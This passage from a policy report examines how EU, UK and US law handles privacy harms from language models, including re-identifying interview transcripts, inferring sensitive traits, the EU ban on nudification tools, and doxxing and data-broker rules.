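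According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, so the EDPS did not need to analyse what the comments said. The Court also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because removing the names may effectively stop an outsider from identifying anyone. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on what the Board knew when it collected their comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify any of them.

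The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection law, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that law defines these terms exactly as the GDPR does. Under the judgment, interviews and most forum posts therefore relate to a person because they express their authors' views, so a regulator only has to ask whether anyone can identify that person.

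The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* applies it to genomic data. Even if a patient's relatives have no access to a dataset, someone else could use the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient. Similarly, a LinkedIn profile can be used to identify the person in an anonymous interview.

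When an organisation publishes data on the internet, anyone can be a recipient, so it has to consider people with a good model and a search engine. Cheap models also reduce the differences in recipients' ability to identify people. A company that receives coded interviews could once say that it had neither the key nor the skill to identify anyone, but now it can only say that it lacks the key.

### What it costs to try every transcript

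The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 show how a fall in price can change the legal answer. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person for their simplest attack. At that rate, trying every transcript would cost

1,250 × $1 = $1,250 to 1,250 × $4 = $5,000

Wen and Li tried all of them and counted 43 likely matches, which would work out at $29 to $116 per match. This is only a rough guide because it combines the cost of one attack with the results of another. Li's earlier attempts cost less than 50 cents each. At that rate, the whole set would cost under $625.

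If a human investigator instead spent two hours on each transcript and charged $50 an hour, the job would cost $125,000, or about $2,900 per match, and would take more than a year of full-time work. A regulator in 2016 could reasonably have called that a disproportionate effort, so the transcripts could have been anonymous then even if they are personal data today.

The publisher of such a dataset could still argue that it is anonymous. Wen and Li confirmed no match for 96.6% of the transcripts, and some of their 43 matches may be wrong because they had no list of real names to check them against. The legal test also concerns what people are reasonably likely to do, and few have any reason to find out which translator uses a chatbot to draft invoices. If identifying a handful of people were enough to make a whole collection personal data, almost no detailed interview could be anonymous, and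 publishers might release much less.

The opposite argument seems stronger. The GDPR protects each person separately, so the failure to identify 1,207 people does not help the other 43. Motive also matters less as re-identification gets cheaper. An employer who wants to know whether its staff have been complaining about AI could try every transcript for less than the price of a good laptop. Wen and Li used a smaller model and a cautious method, so a determined attacker might identify more people. Because the publisher cannot tell in advance which transcripts will reveal someone's identity, it would have to treat the whole set as personal data or remove a lot more detail.

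If the publisher keeps a record of who gave which interview, the transcripts are personal data for the publisher, whether or not outsiders can identify the interviewees.

None of this would make publication unlawful in itself. Anthropic says its participants consented to the release, and consent is one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data. But where the GDPR applies, consent has to be informed, so a publisher that relies on it should probably warn people that a stranger with a chatbot might work out who they are.

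### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if another organisation does. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission presented this as taking account of the *SRB* judgment. The EDPB and the EDPS disagreed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the head of the EDPS as saying that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

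The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, dropped the new definition in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In place of the definition, the Council drafted a new Article 29a. According to a Council paper, the article would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the recitals into the binding text and call for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymised data stops being personal for outsiders. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a paragraph about passing such data to someone who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people.

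By September, the draft had moved partway back towards the Commission's position. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that the draft described pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, but left the general definition of personal data unchanged. Supporters of the Commission's approach had already complained about the earlier drafts. Barczentewicz (2026) argued in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the statute, lengthening the recitals and leaving more of the interpretation to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

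The Council's agreed position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027. Marina Kaljurand, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, opposes changing the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The GDPR's present wording therefore still applies.

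If the Council's approach becomes law, its effect will depend largely on when an organisation counts as unable to identify someone. A firm might, for example, receive 50,000 coded customer chats without the key. If it counts as able to identify the customers whenever a cheap model with web search could do so, the new rule will exempt very little free text. If only the firm's existing tools and plans count, it could hold very revealing chats outside the GDPR until an employee decided to find out who the customers were.

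### Is the inference covered?

An inference about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A model's guess that a customer earns €30,000 a year is an assessment too.

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice applied these rules to sensitive information that can be deduced from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published details from the declarations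 online. The Court held that publishing the name of a declarant's partner amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

Later judgments confirmed that the prohibition is broad. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court said it applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain that information. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

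These judgments are a serious obstacle for a business that wants to infer customers' health or politics from their messages, because it would usually need their explicit consent. The exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public" applies only if the person meant to publish that information. It would not cover a religion inferred from someone's mention of fasting in a post about shift patterns.

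The limits of this reasoning are less clear. A capable model can infer something sensitive from almost any long text. If that possibility alone made text sensitive data, a forum's entire archive would qualify, and its operator might need explicit consent from every user just to store it. But a rule that covered only inferences someone had actually drawn would not fit C-184/20, where publishing the name was enough. Courts could ask how easily and reliably an ordinary reader could make the deduction, but they would then have to decide whether to assume that reader has a language model.

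### Seeing, correcting and challenging inferences

People can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, including inferences, and how it reached some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

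But a person has to suspect that a profile exists before asking for it. Suppose a business infers one attribute for each of a million customers, using a model that is right 57% of the time, as Llama 3.1 8B was on the synthetic comments. The business would hold 430,000 wrong entries, and each affected customer would have to ask for theirs and spot the mistake.

Correcting an inference can also be difficult. The Court said in *Nowak* that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. A company might similarly argue that its file accurately records the model's estimate. That argument is weaker if the company treats the estimate as a fact when it sets a price.

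The Omnibus may also affect access requests. The Commission's draft would have treated some requests made for purposes other than data protection as abusive. The Council of the EU instead wrote in February that the company must demonstrate abusive intent. The difference matters to people who suspect that they have lost money or work because of a profile. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

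Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little control over how companies assess them. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

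The EU has not adopted this right, but it would work well for regulating companies that profile people. A company would struggle to defend a 57% accuracy rate, and a regulator could check its figures using tests like those in the earlier sections. The reliability requirement would become less useful as models improved, because an accurate guess that someone is pregnant can do more harm than an inaccurate one. The regulator would then have to rely on the requirement that the inference be acceptable, which is much more a matter of opinion. The proposal would not help against stalkers, because they would not write a justification.

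### Is the model covered?

The EDPB addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024*, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The likelihood that someone could extract that data from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user would obtain it through queries, even by accident. Both tests again take account of all the means reasonably likely to be used.

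Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view a few months earlier. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, so the model itself contains no personal data, although its outputs may. On that view, a person could demand corrections from a company that runs a chatbot, but would have no claim over the model's weights.

Wen and Li's results support the EDPB's approach, at least for large models. Three open-weight models named some interviewees without searching the web, so they must have stored facts that tied those people to their names. The models' developers would find it hard to argue that the weights are anonymous. A small model probably stores facts about fewer private individuals and might be closer to qualifying as anonymous.

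But the EDPB's test concerns the people in the training data, and a model can profile someone who was never in it. A developer could remove every trace of personal data from a model and pass the test without reducing the model's ability to infer personal information.

If the weights contain personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for the training and has to respond when people ask it to delete their data. It could remove someone's data from the next version but not from copies already downloaded. The EDPB expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check, as far as is appropriate, whether the developer trained it lawfully. This gives regulators some leverage over European businesses that build products on downloaded models.

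The Omnibus would relax some of these duties. The Council of the EU's February draft would allow traces of sensitive data to remain in a model if removing them took disproportionate effort, provided that the developer could "effectively protect such data from being used to infer outputs". The developer of a hosted model could try to meet this condition with a filter, but it is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could meet it.

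The Council's October text also contains Article 88bis, on processing personal data for AI. Companies can already use personal data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the article would in effect presume this interest prevails whenever a company develops or uses AI. If so, a business could more easily justify profiling people with a language model than with a spreadsheet.

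That may overstate the change. Under the February draft, every other condition for relying on a legitimate interest would still apply, and Rudl reports that people would keep their right to object. A company also can't use a legitimate interest to get around the separate rules on sensitive data. But the right to object is of limited use to bystanders, who often don't know that anyone is processing their data.

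### Who is responsible on a private laptop?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Someone who runs a model at home to find a stranger is the controller.

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept an address book would have to comply with the law. The exemption covers someone who asks a model where they took their own holiday pictures, and probably also someone who asks where a friend took theirs.

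The Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden had put details about her colleagues, including one woman's foot injury, on a web page. The Court held that publishing information to an unlimited number of people is not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner had installed a camera after repeated attacks on his house. He could not rely on the exemption because the camera also filmed the public street and the house opposite.

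A stalker who posts the target's address therefore falls under the GDPR, but it is less clear whether one who keeps it to himself does. He could argue that he used his own computer for his own purposes and told nobody. The target could reply that, as in *Ryneš*, watching someone else went beyond his own private life. The target's argument seems stronger, but the Court has not ruled on a case like this.

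Winning that argument would give the target a right to compensation and let the regulator impose fines, but it would not make the search easier to detect. Much of the GDPR would also fit the situation badly, since a stalker who counted as a controller would have to notify the person he was stalking. Police and criminal law are better suited to this case.

The developer who published the weights is almost certainly not a controller of the search. Under the recital on household activities, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for those activities, which includes a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. But the developer of a downloaded model never receives the photograph or learns who is using the model. The Court has sometimes held two parties jointly responsible. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it did so when a website embedded a Facebook button that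 sent visitors' data to Facebook, but it limited the website's responsibility to the steps over which the website had some control.

Another recital says only that regulators and lawmakers should encourage the makers of products to take data protection into account. The EU could require makers to do this, but it would then have to decide which general models are too good at inferring personal information.

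### What regulators have fined and collected

The case of Clearview AI is the best evidence of how the GDPR works against a vendor abroad. Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the web and sells a face-search engine to police. Regulators found that it had no legal ground for collecting images of Europeans' faces.

| Regulator | Fine | Collected, as far as is publicly known |
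|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the first order | Nothing |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Nothing |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Nothing, after years of appeals |

The four EU countries have fined Clearview €95.7 million in total. The company has no office in the EU and argues that European law does not apply to it. A British tribunal accepted a version of that argument in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the British regulator did have jurisdiction. The Dutch regulator has said it is looking into whether it can hold the company's directors personally responsible.

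Regulators have had more success acting against a vendor's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police about €250,000 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. A vendor that cannot sell to European police forces or companies loses much of its European market, even if it never pays a fine. Acting against customers works less well when a product is sold cheaply to the public, like the YouTube comment tool.

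Clearview did have to settle a case in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved an agreement under Illinois's biometric privacy law that gave the affected people a 23% stake in the company, valued at about $52 million. That law allows individuals to sue, and an American court can enforce its orders against an American company.

No European regulator is publicly known to have fined anyone for using a language model to infer facts about strangers. Some related cases concern services whose use reveals sensitive information about a person. Norway fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers, reasoning that using Grindr by itself reveals something about a person's sexual orientation. According to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine in 2026 over sensitive Grindr data.

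In 2025, a Norwegian man complained with noyb's help that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. ChatGPT had falsely described him as having murdered two of his children, alongside correct details about his home town and family. OpenAI is a known company with a European office, so a regulator can at least send it questions. If a downloaded model had produced the same story, he would probably never have seen it.

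### California and the gaps in US law

The definition of personal information in California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business drew them from public information. The business does not have to reveal how it drew the inferences if the method is a trade secret.

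Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. European regulators instead assess case by case whether an AI system contains personal data.

The Californian law is narrower in other ways. It covers businesses with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, those that trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households, and those that earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. It may not cover a small vendor, and it never covers a private individual. The right to delete applies only to what a business collected from the person, so the business could keep a profile built from other sources. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information only if the business handles it to infer characteristics about them. The Court said in the Meta case that the company's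 purpose makes no difference under EU law.

California has begun to enforce its privacy law against the sharing of data that can indirectly reveal sensitive facts about people. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, shared article titles with advertisers. Some titles suggested that the reader had already been diagnosed with a condition such as HIV. The harm came from what an advertiser could infer from the titles, although no language model was involved.

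The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) cover hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. They protect a doctor's record that a patient has diabetes, but not a marketing company's inference of diabetes from the patient's Reddit posts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports used for decisions about credit, jobs and insurance, so a vendor that sold inferred profiles to employers might have to let people dispute them, while a vendor that sold the same profiles for advertising usually would not.

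HIPAA also treats anonymised records differently. A hospital may consider records de-identified after removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, the last two digits of the ZIP code (or all five in sparsely populated areas) and all dates except the year, as long as it does not know that what remains could identify someone. This protects well against the kind of matching that Sweeney did, but a doctor's free-text notes might still mention an unusual job and a hobby, which a language model could use to identify the patient. Alternatively, the hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, and the expert can take new models into account.

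The Federal Trade Commission has a general power to act against unfair business practices. In January 2025 it finalised an order against the data broker Gravy Analytics, which it had accused of using the movements of people's phones to infer their health decisions, political activities and religious views, and of selling those inferences. The order restricted the company's use of sensitive location data but imposed no fine. Because the Commission proceeds case by case, a change in its priorities can leave people with little federal protection against such inferences.

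### The five test cases

| Test case | What data protection law requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Stalker** | In the EU, probably the duties of a controller, and certainly if he publishes what he finds. California's law does not apply to him. | Nobody may know about the search until he acts on it. |
| **Profiling business** | In the EU, a legal ground for each profile and usually explicit consent for sensitive inferences. It must show people their profiles in both the EU and California. | Customers rarely know that there is a profile to ask about. |
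| **Vendor** | Full duties if it collects people's data or runs the searches itself, but few if it only sells software that runs on the buyer's computer. | A vendor abroad can ignore European fines, as Clearview has. |
| **Dataset publisher** | An assessment of whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify people in the data, and a controller's duties if so. | The answer can change after release, when nobody can recall the data. |
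| **State agency** | EU police forces follow a separate data protection law. EU data protection law does not cover national security. | A foreign agency is out of reach. |

Data protection law blocks fewer legitimate uses than limits on models would, because it can treat two users of the same model differently. EU countries must provide exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression, so a reporter can check where a photograph came from. A hospital can test whether its own records are safe to release, since it already holds them lawfully and has a duty to keep them secure. Outside researchers have a harder time, because measuring how easily strangers can identify people requires processing the personal data of people who never agreed to take part, and the special rules for research vary from one EU country to another.

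## Banning products and punishing uses

The GDPR mostly places duties on organisations, and a stalker or a vendor abroad can often ignore them. Lawmakers can act more directly by banning a product, so that nobody may supply it. They can also ban or license a use, so that a company may own a language model but not use it to guess its customers' religion. Or they can make an individual's act a crime, such as publishing someone's address to frighten them.

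The EU has recently tried a product ban on "nudifiers", apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. Like profiling and geolocation, this can be done with small models, as Puri's estimates suggest.

### The EU's ban on nudifiers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of how much compute was used to train the system. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

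Both prohibitions bind providers, who put a system on the EU market or into service, and deployers, who use one. A provider may not supply a system intended to make the banned material. It also may not supply a general-purpose tool if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of how the tool works, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks these prohibitions only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency may therefore use a poorly protected image generator for ordinary work, even if the provider broke the law by supplying it.

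The regulation's recitals list safeguards a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers also have to correct misuse they observe or others report.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to a regulator or go directly to court. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. Those companies are much easier to reach than an anonymous app developer.

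### How the ban treats open-weight models

The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that a supplier places a system on the market if it supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Alibaba would have trouble arguing that its free models are not part of its business, but a hobbyist who uploads a nudifying model for fun might have a better case that the upload is not a commercial activity.

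It is also unclear when a file of weights counts as an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system that also needs other parts, such as a user interface, before people can use it. The EU's recitals mention open-source releases when discussing how providers should correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases. But the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. For open weights, that might mean only fixing the version on the download page.

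Much will depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". A model fails the test if users can get past its refusals by rewording a request. If they have to fine-tune it first, the modification may be significant enough that the original developer is not in breach. But once one person has published a version without refusals, everyone else only has to download it. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle the question for regulators, but not for the courts.

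Before the EU adopted the ban, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that liability should pass to whoever removes the safeguards, because a ban could otherwise punish open-source developers for misuse they had tried to prevent. This is a fair way to divide the blame, but it does little for a victim if the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous.

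The ban may also fail to cover many of the people behind such sites. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. That figure includes search results for pages that no longer exist, and they found live manipulated images of eight members. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier beside a politician's biography or portrait. The owner of a gateway page may not supply or use any AI system, so the ban may not apply. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to these pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, and to impose duties on hosts, app stores and payment companies.

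Britain has made its product ban part of criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences of making or supplying nudification tools. A criminal offence is a stronger threat than a fine to someone who has no company at stake, if the police can find them.

### Would a similar ban work for geolocation or re-identification?

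A filter can often recognise a realistic nude of someone who did not agree to it, and such an image is harmful whoever asks for it. But a geolocation answer, such as the name of a street in Lisbon, is harmful only if it goes to someone who would misuse it, and a filter cannot detect that from the answer.

Consent is also harder to apply here than to nude images, which show the person whose consent matters. A photograph taken from a bedroom window may show nobody. To ask the writer of an anonymous post for consent, the provider would first have to identify them, which is the harm the rule is supposed to prevent.

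The EU's test for general-purpose tools would cover nearly every capable model that reads images. Even small models can often name the city in a photograph, so geolocation is clearly a foreseeable and repeatable result. Each provider would then need safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. Suppose that one geolocation request in 1,000 comes from a stalker, and that a filter stops 90% of those requests but also refuses 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 900 from stalkers and refuse

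999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

from everyone else, or about 55 lawful requests for each harmful one. A company that hosts its model could do better by watching for accounts that submit many photographs of the same person's surroundings, but the developer of a downloaded model could not.

Banning products by their purpose is more promising. Lawmakers could ban the sale of tools designed to profile a person without their knowledge, such as the YouTube comment tool. GeoSpy would be a harder case, because it was designed to work out where photographs were taken, which journalists have good reasons to do. Lawmakers would do better to require its vendor to check who its customers are, log their searches and close the accounts of those who ask for help with stalking. Graylark could have done all of this before it opened GeoSpy to the public.

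A ban would also need an exception for testing. As a precedent, the child-abuse prohibition does not apply where national law gives someone a defence, and according to the recitals this covers testing whether a system complies. A hospital testing its own records would need similar protection.

### Uses that the AI Act already bans

The AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. Three of these bans address harms similar to those in the test cases, but none covers most profiling by language models.

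The Act bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or security-camera footage. That describes Clearview's business, but the ban does not cover a company that scrapes forum posts to match writing to names, or pictures of living rooms to match photographs to homes.

Another ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferring someone's religion from the content of their posts, because that content is not biometric data. Income is not on the list, so the ban does not prevent a company from guessing a caller's income from their voice.

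The third ban forbids using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police can still use a prediction that also draws on other evidence, which leaves them considerable latitude. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so it would probably not apply at all to an intelligence agency that screens posts for critics.

The ban on social scoring might fill part of the gap. It covers private companies as well as governments, and applies when someone scores people over time on their behaviour or inferred characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A shop might break the ban if it refused customers refunds because of a personality score based on their social media posts, but it would be harder to show a breach if the shop only charged them slightly more. The European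 Commission has published guidelines on these bans, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### The high-risk list

The AI Act allows some other sensitive uses but attaches duties to them. It lists certain uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, insurance and policing as "high-risk". Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A provider can normally argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people.

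These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. According to Cooley, a law firm, the new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified.

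The European Union's exemption for older systems is generous. Under the recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that sold its first applicant-profiling tool in November 2027 could keep selling it in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Most vendors will probably want to replace the language models in their products because these go out of date quickly, but it is unclear when doing so counts as a significant change of design.

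| Example | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Guessing someone's religion from their face | Banned |
| Guessing someone's religion from their posts | Neither banned nor high-risk, unless for a listed use |
| Predicting crime from a personality profile alone | Banned |
| Profiling a suspect during a police investigation | High-risk |
| Judging job applicants by traits inferred from their posts | High-risk |
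| Pricing life insurance using an inferred illness | High-risk |
| Pricing car insurance using an inferred illness | Neither |
| Private landlord screening tenants by inferred income | Neither |
| Shop setting prices by inferred income | Usually neither |

Most of the profiling business's likely activities fall in the "neither" rows. Data protection law still applies to them, but the AI Act adds little.

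Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans one of these uses outright by forbidding online platforms to show users advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as their health or politics. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explains that the ban applies even when the GDPR would allow the platform to process the data, so a user's explicit consent to the processing does not lift it. The rule is clear, and a regulator can check compliance by buying advertisements. But it exempts small platforms, and it does not apply to a shop that uses the same inference to set its own prices.

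Lawmakers can also require permission for each use. The AI Act does this for live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. A similar rule could cover police searches with Raven, the tool that matches rooms to homes. Officers could still use it to look for an abused child, but having to submit a written request would make it harder to misuse the tool for personal reasons, such as finding an ex-wife.

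### Offences by individuals

The AI Act is poorly suited to punishing private individuals because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude at home is therefore probably not a deployer, although a regulator might argue that a crime is never purely personal. National criminal law has to deal with such people.

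In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) compares how countries punish sexual deepfakes. Most countries with such laws punish people who share the images, but a growing number also punish people who create them. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to intentionally create such an image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. South Korea punishes creating one with up to seven years in prison and watching one with up to three.

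Lawmakers face the same choice with inferences. They can punish a person for working out a stranger's name or address, or only for publishing it. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 punishes re-identification itself. Australia's 2024 amendments to its Criminal Code and section 653.2 of California's Penal Code punish doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to harm them.

| Law | What a prosecutor must prove | Protection for journalists and researchers | Maximum penalty |
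|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, section 171** | The person knowingly or recklessly re-identified de-identified data without permission from the organisation that de-identified it | Defences for journalism, academic work and testing, subject to conditions | A fine |
| **Australia, sections 474.17C and 474.17D** | The person published personal data by phone or internet in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | No specific defence, but ordinary reporting should not be menacing or harassing | Six years in prison, or seven if the victim was targeted for a characteristic such as race or religion |
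| **California, section 653.2** | The person published someone's details without consent, intending to make them fear for their safety and aiming to bring about imminent harassment or injury by others | No specific defence, but the required intent excludes ordinary reporting | One year in jail and a $1,000 fine |

If British law applied, Section 171 would cover someone who named the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, because Anthropic had removed identifying details. It probably would not cover someone who unmasked a Hacker News user. People on such sites choose their own pseudonyms, so no organisation has de-identified their posts and there is no one whose permission the attacker would need. Section 171 also does not cover working out where a photograph was taken or what its owner earns, because neither is re-identification.

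The word "recklessly" could matter more as models improve. Ko and colleagues found that a model may identify someone during an ordinary analysis. An analyst who knew this could happen and still ran the model on pseudonymised patient records might be reckless, even if they never intended to identify anyone.

Researchers who test whether data is safe have a defence under section 172. They must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, must not intend to cause damage or distress, and must tell the regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. Li told Anthropic about the interviews the day after their release, which would have met the deadline. The defence for journalists also requires a reasonable belief that re-identification was in the public interest. These conditions are sensible, but researchers would still have to trust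 a court to agree about the public interest.

California also has a civil rule that forbids anyone to re-identify patient data that a hospital has de-identified, except for purposes such as treatment, research, and testing done under a contract with the data's lawful holder. An outside researcher who tested the data without such a contract would have to rely on the research exception.

The doxxing laws protect people the attacker has misidentified as well as those correctly identified. Anyone who posted the Missouri gun-shop owner's real address to get him harassed, for example, would have published real personal data about him. However, neither law covers a stalker who works out an address and tells nobody. In the Netherlands, by contrast, it has been a crime since 2024 to obtain someone's identifying details in order to frighten them, even without publishing anything.

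These laws have produced few well-known cases. No prosecution under section 171 is widely known, although the offence has existed since 2018. Australia's offences date only from December 2024. Prosecutors also have broader stalking and harassment laws, which may be easier to use. Hong Kong shows that a regulator can enforce a doxxing law if it has the powers and is willing to use them. Hong Kong rewrote its offence in 2021 and let its privacy commissioner prosecute, and in December 2022 a court jailed a man for eight months for posting a former girlfriend's details. But the government passed that law after protesters had published the details of police officers, and a broad doxxing offence can also protect officials from people trying to hold them to account.

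### Rules on data brokers

A stalker may not need a model if a broker already sells the address. In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge went to the New Jersey home of a federal judge, Esther Salas, and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers, but not ordinary residents, demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses. A company that fails to comply within ten business days can owe at least $1,000 per violation.

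California's Delete Act lets any California resident send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests and delete the data at least every 45 days. But the law does not cover information from public records, and property records often contain an address. It also does not cover companies that sell software for inferring personal information rather than the information itself.

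Since 2024, federal law has barred American data brokers from transferring sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. This could make it somewhat harder for a foreign agency to unmask a critic in the United States, although the agency could still collect the critic's public posts.

### Free speech in the United States

American courts often treat information as speech, which limits what lawmakers can ban. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A vendor of inferred profiles could rely on that decision. But the Court objected partly because Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, so a privacy law that restricted everyone would have a better chance of being upheld.

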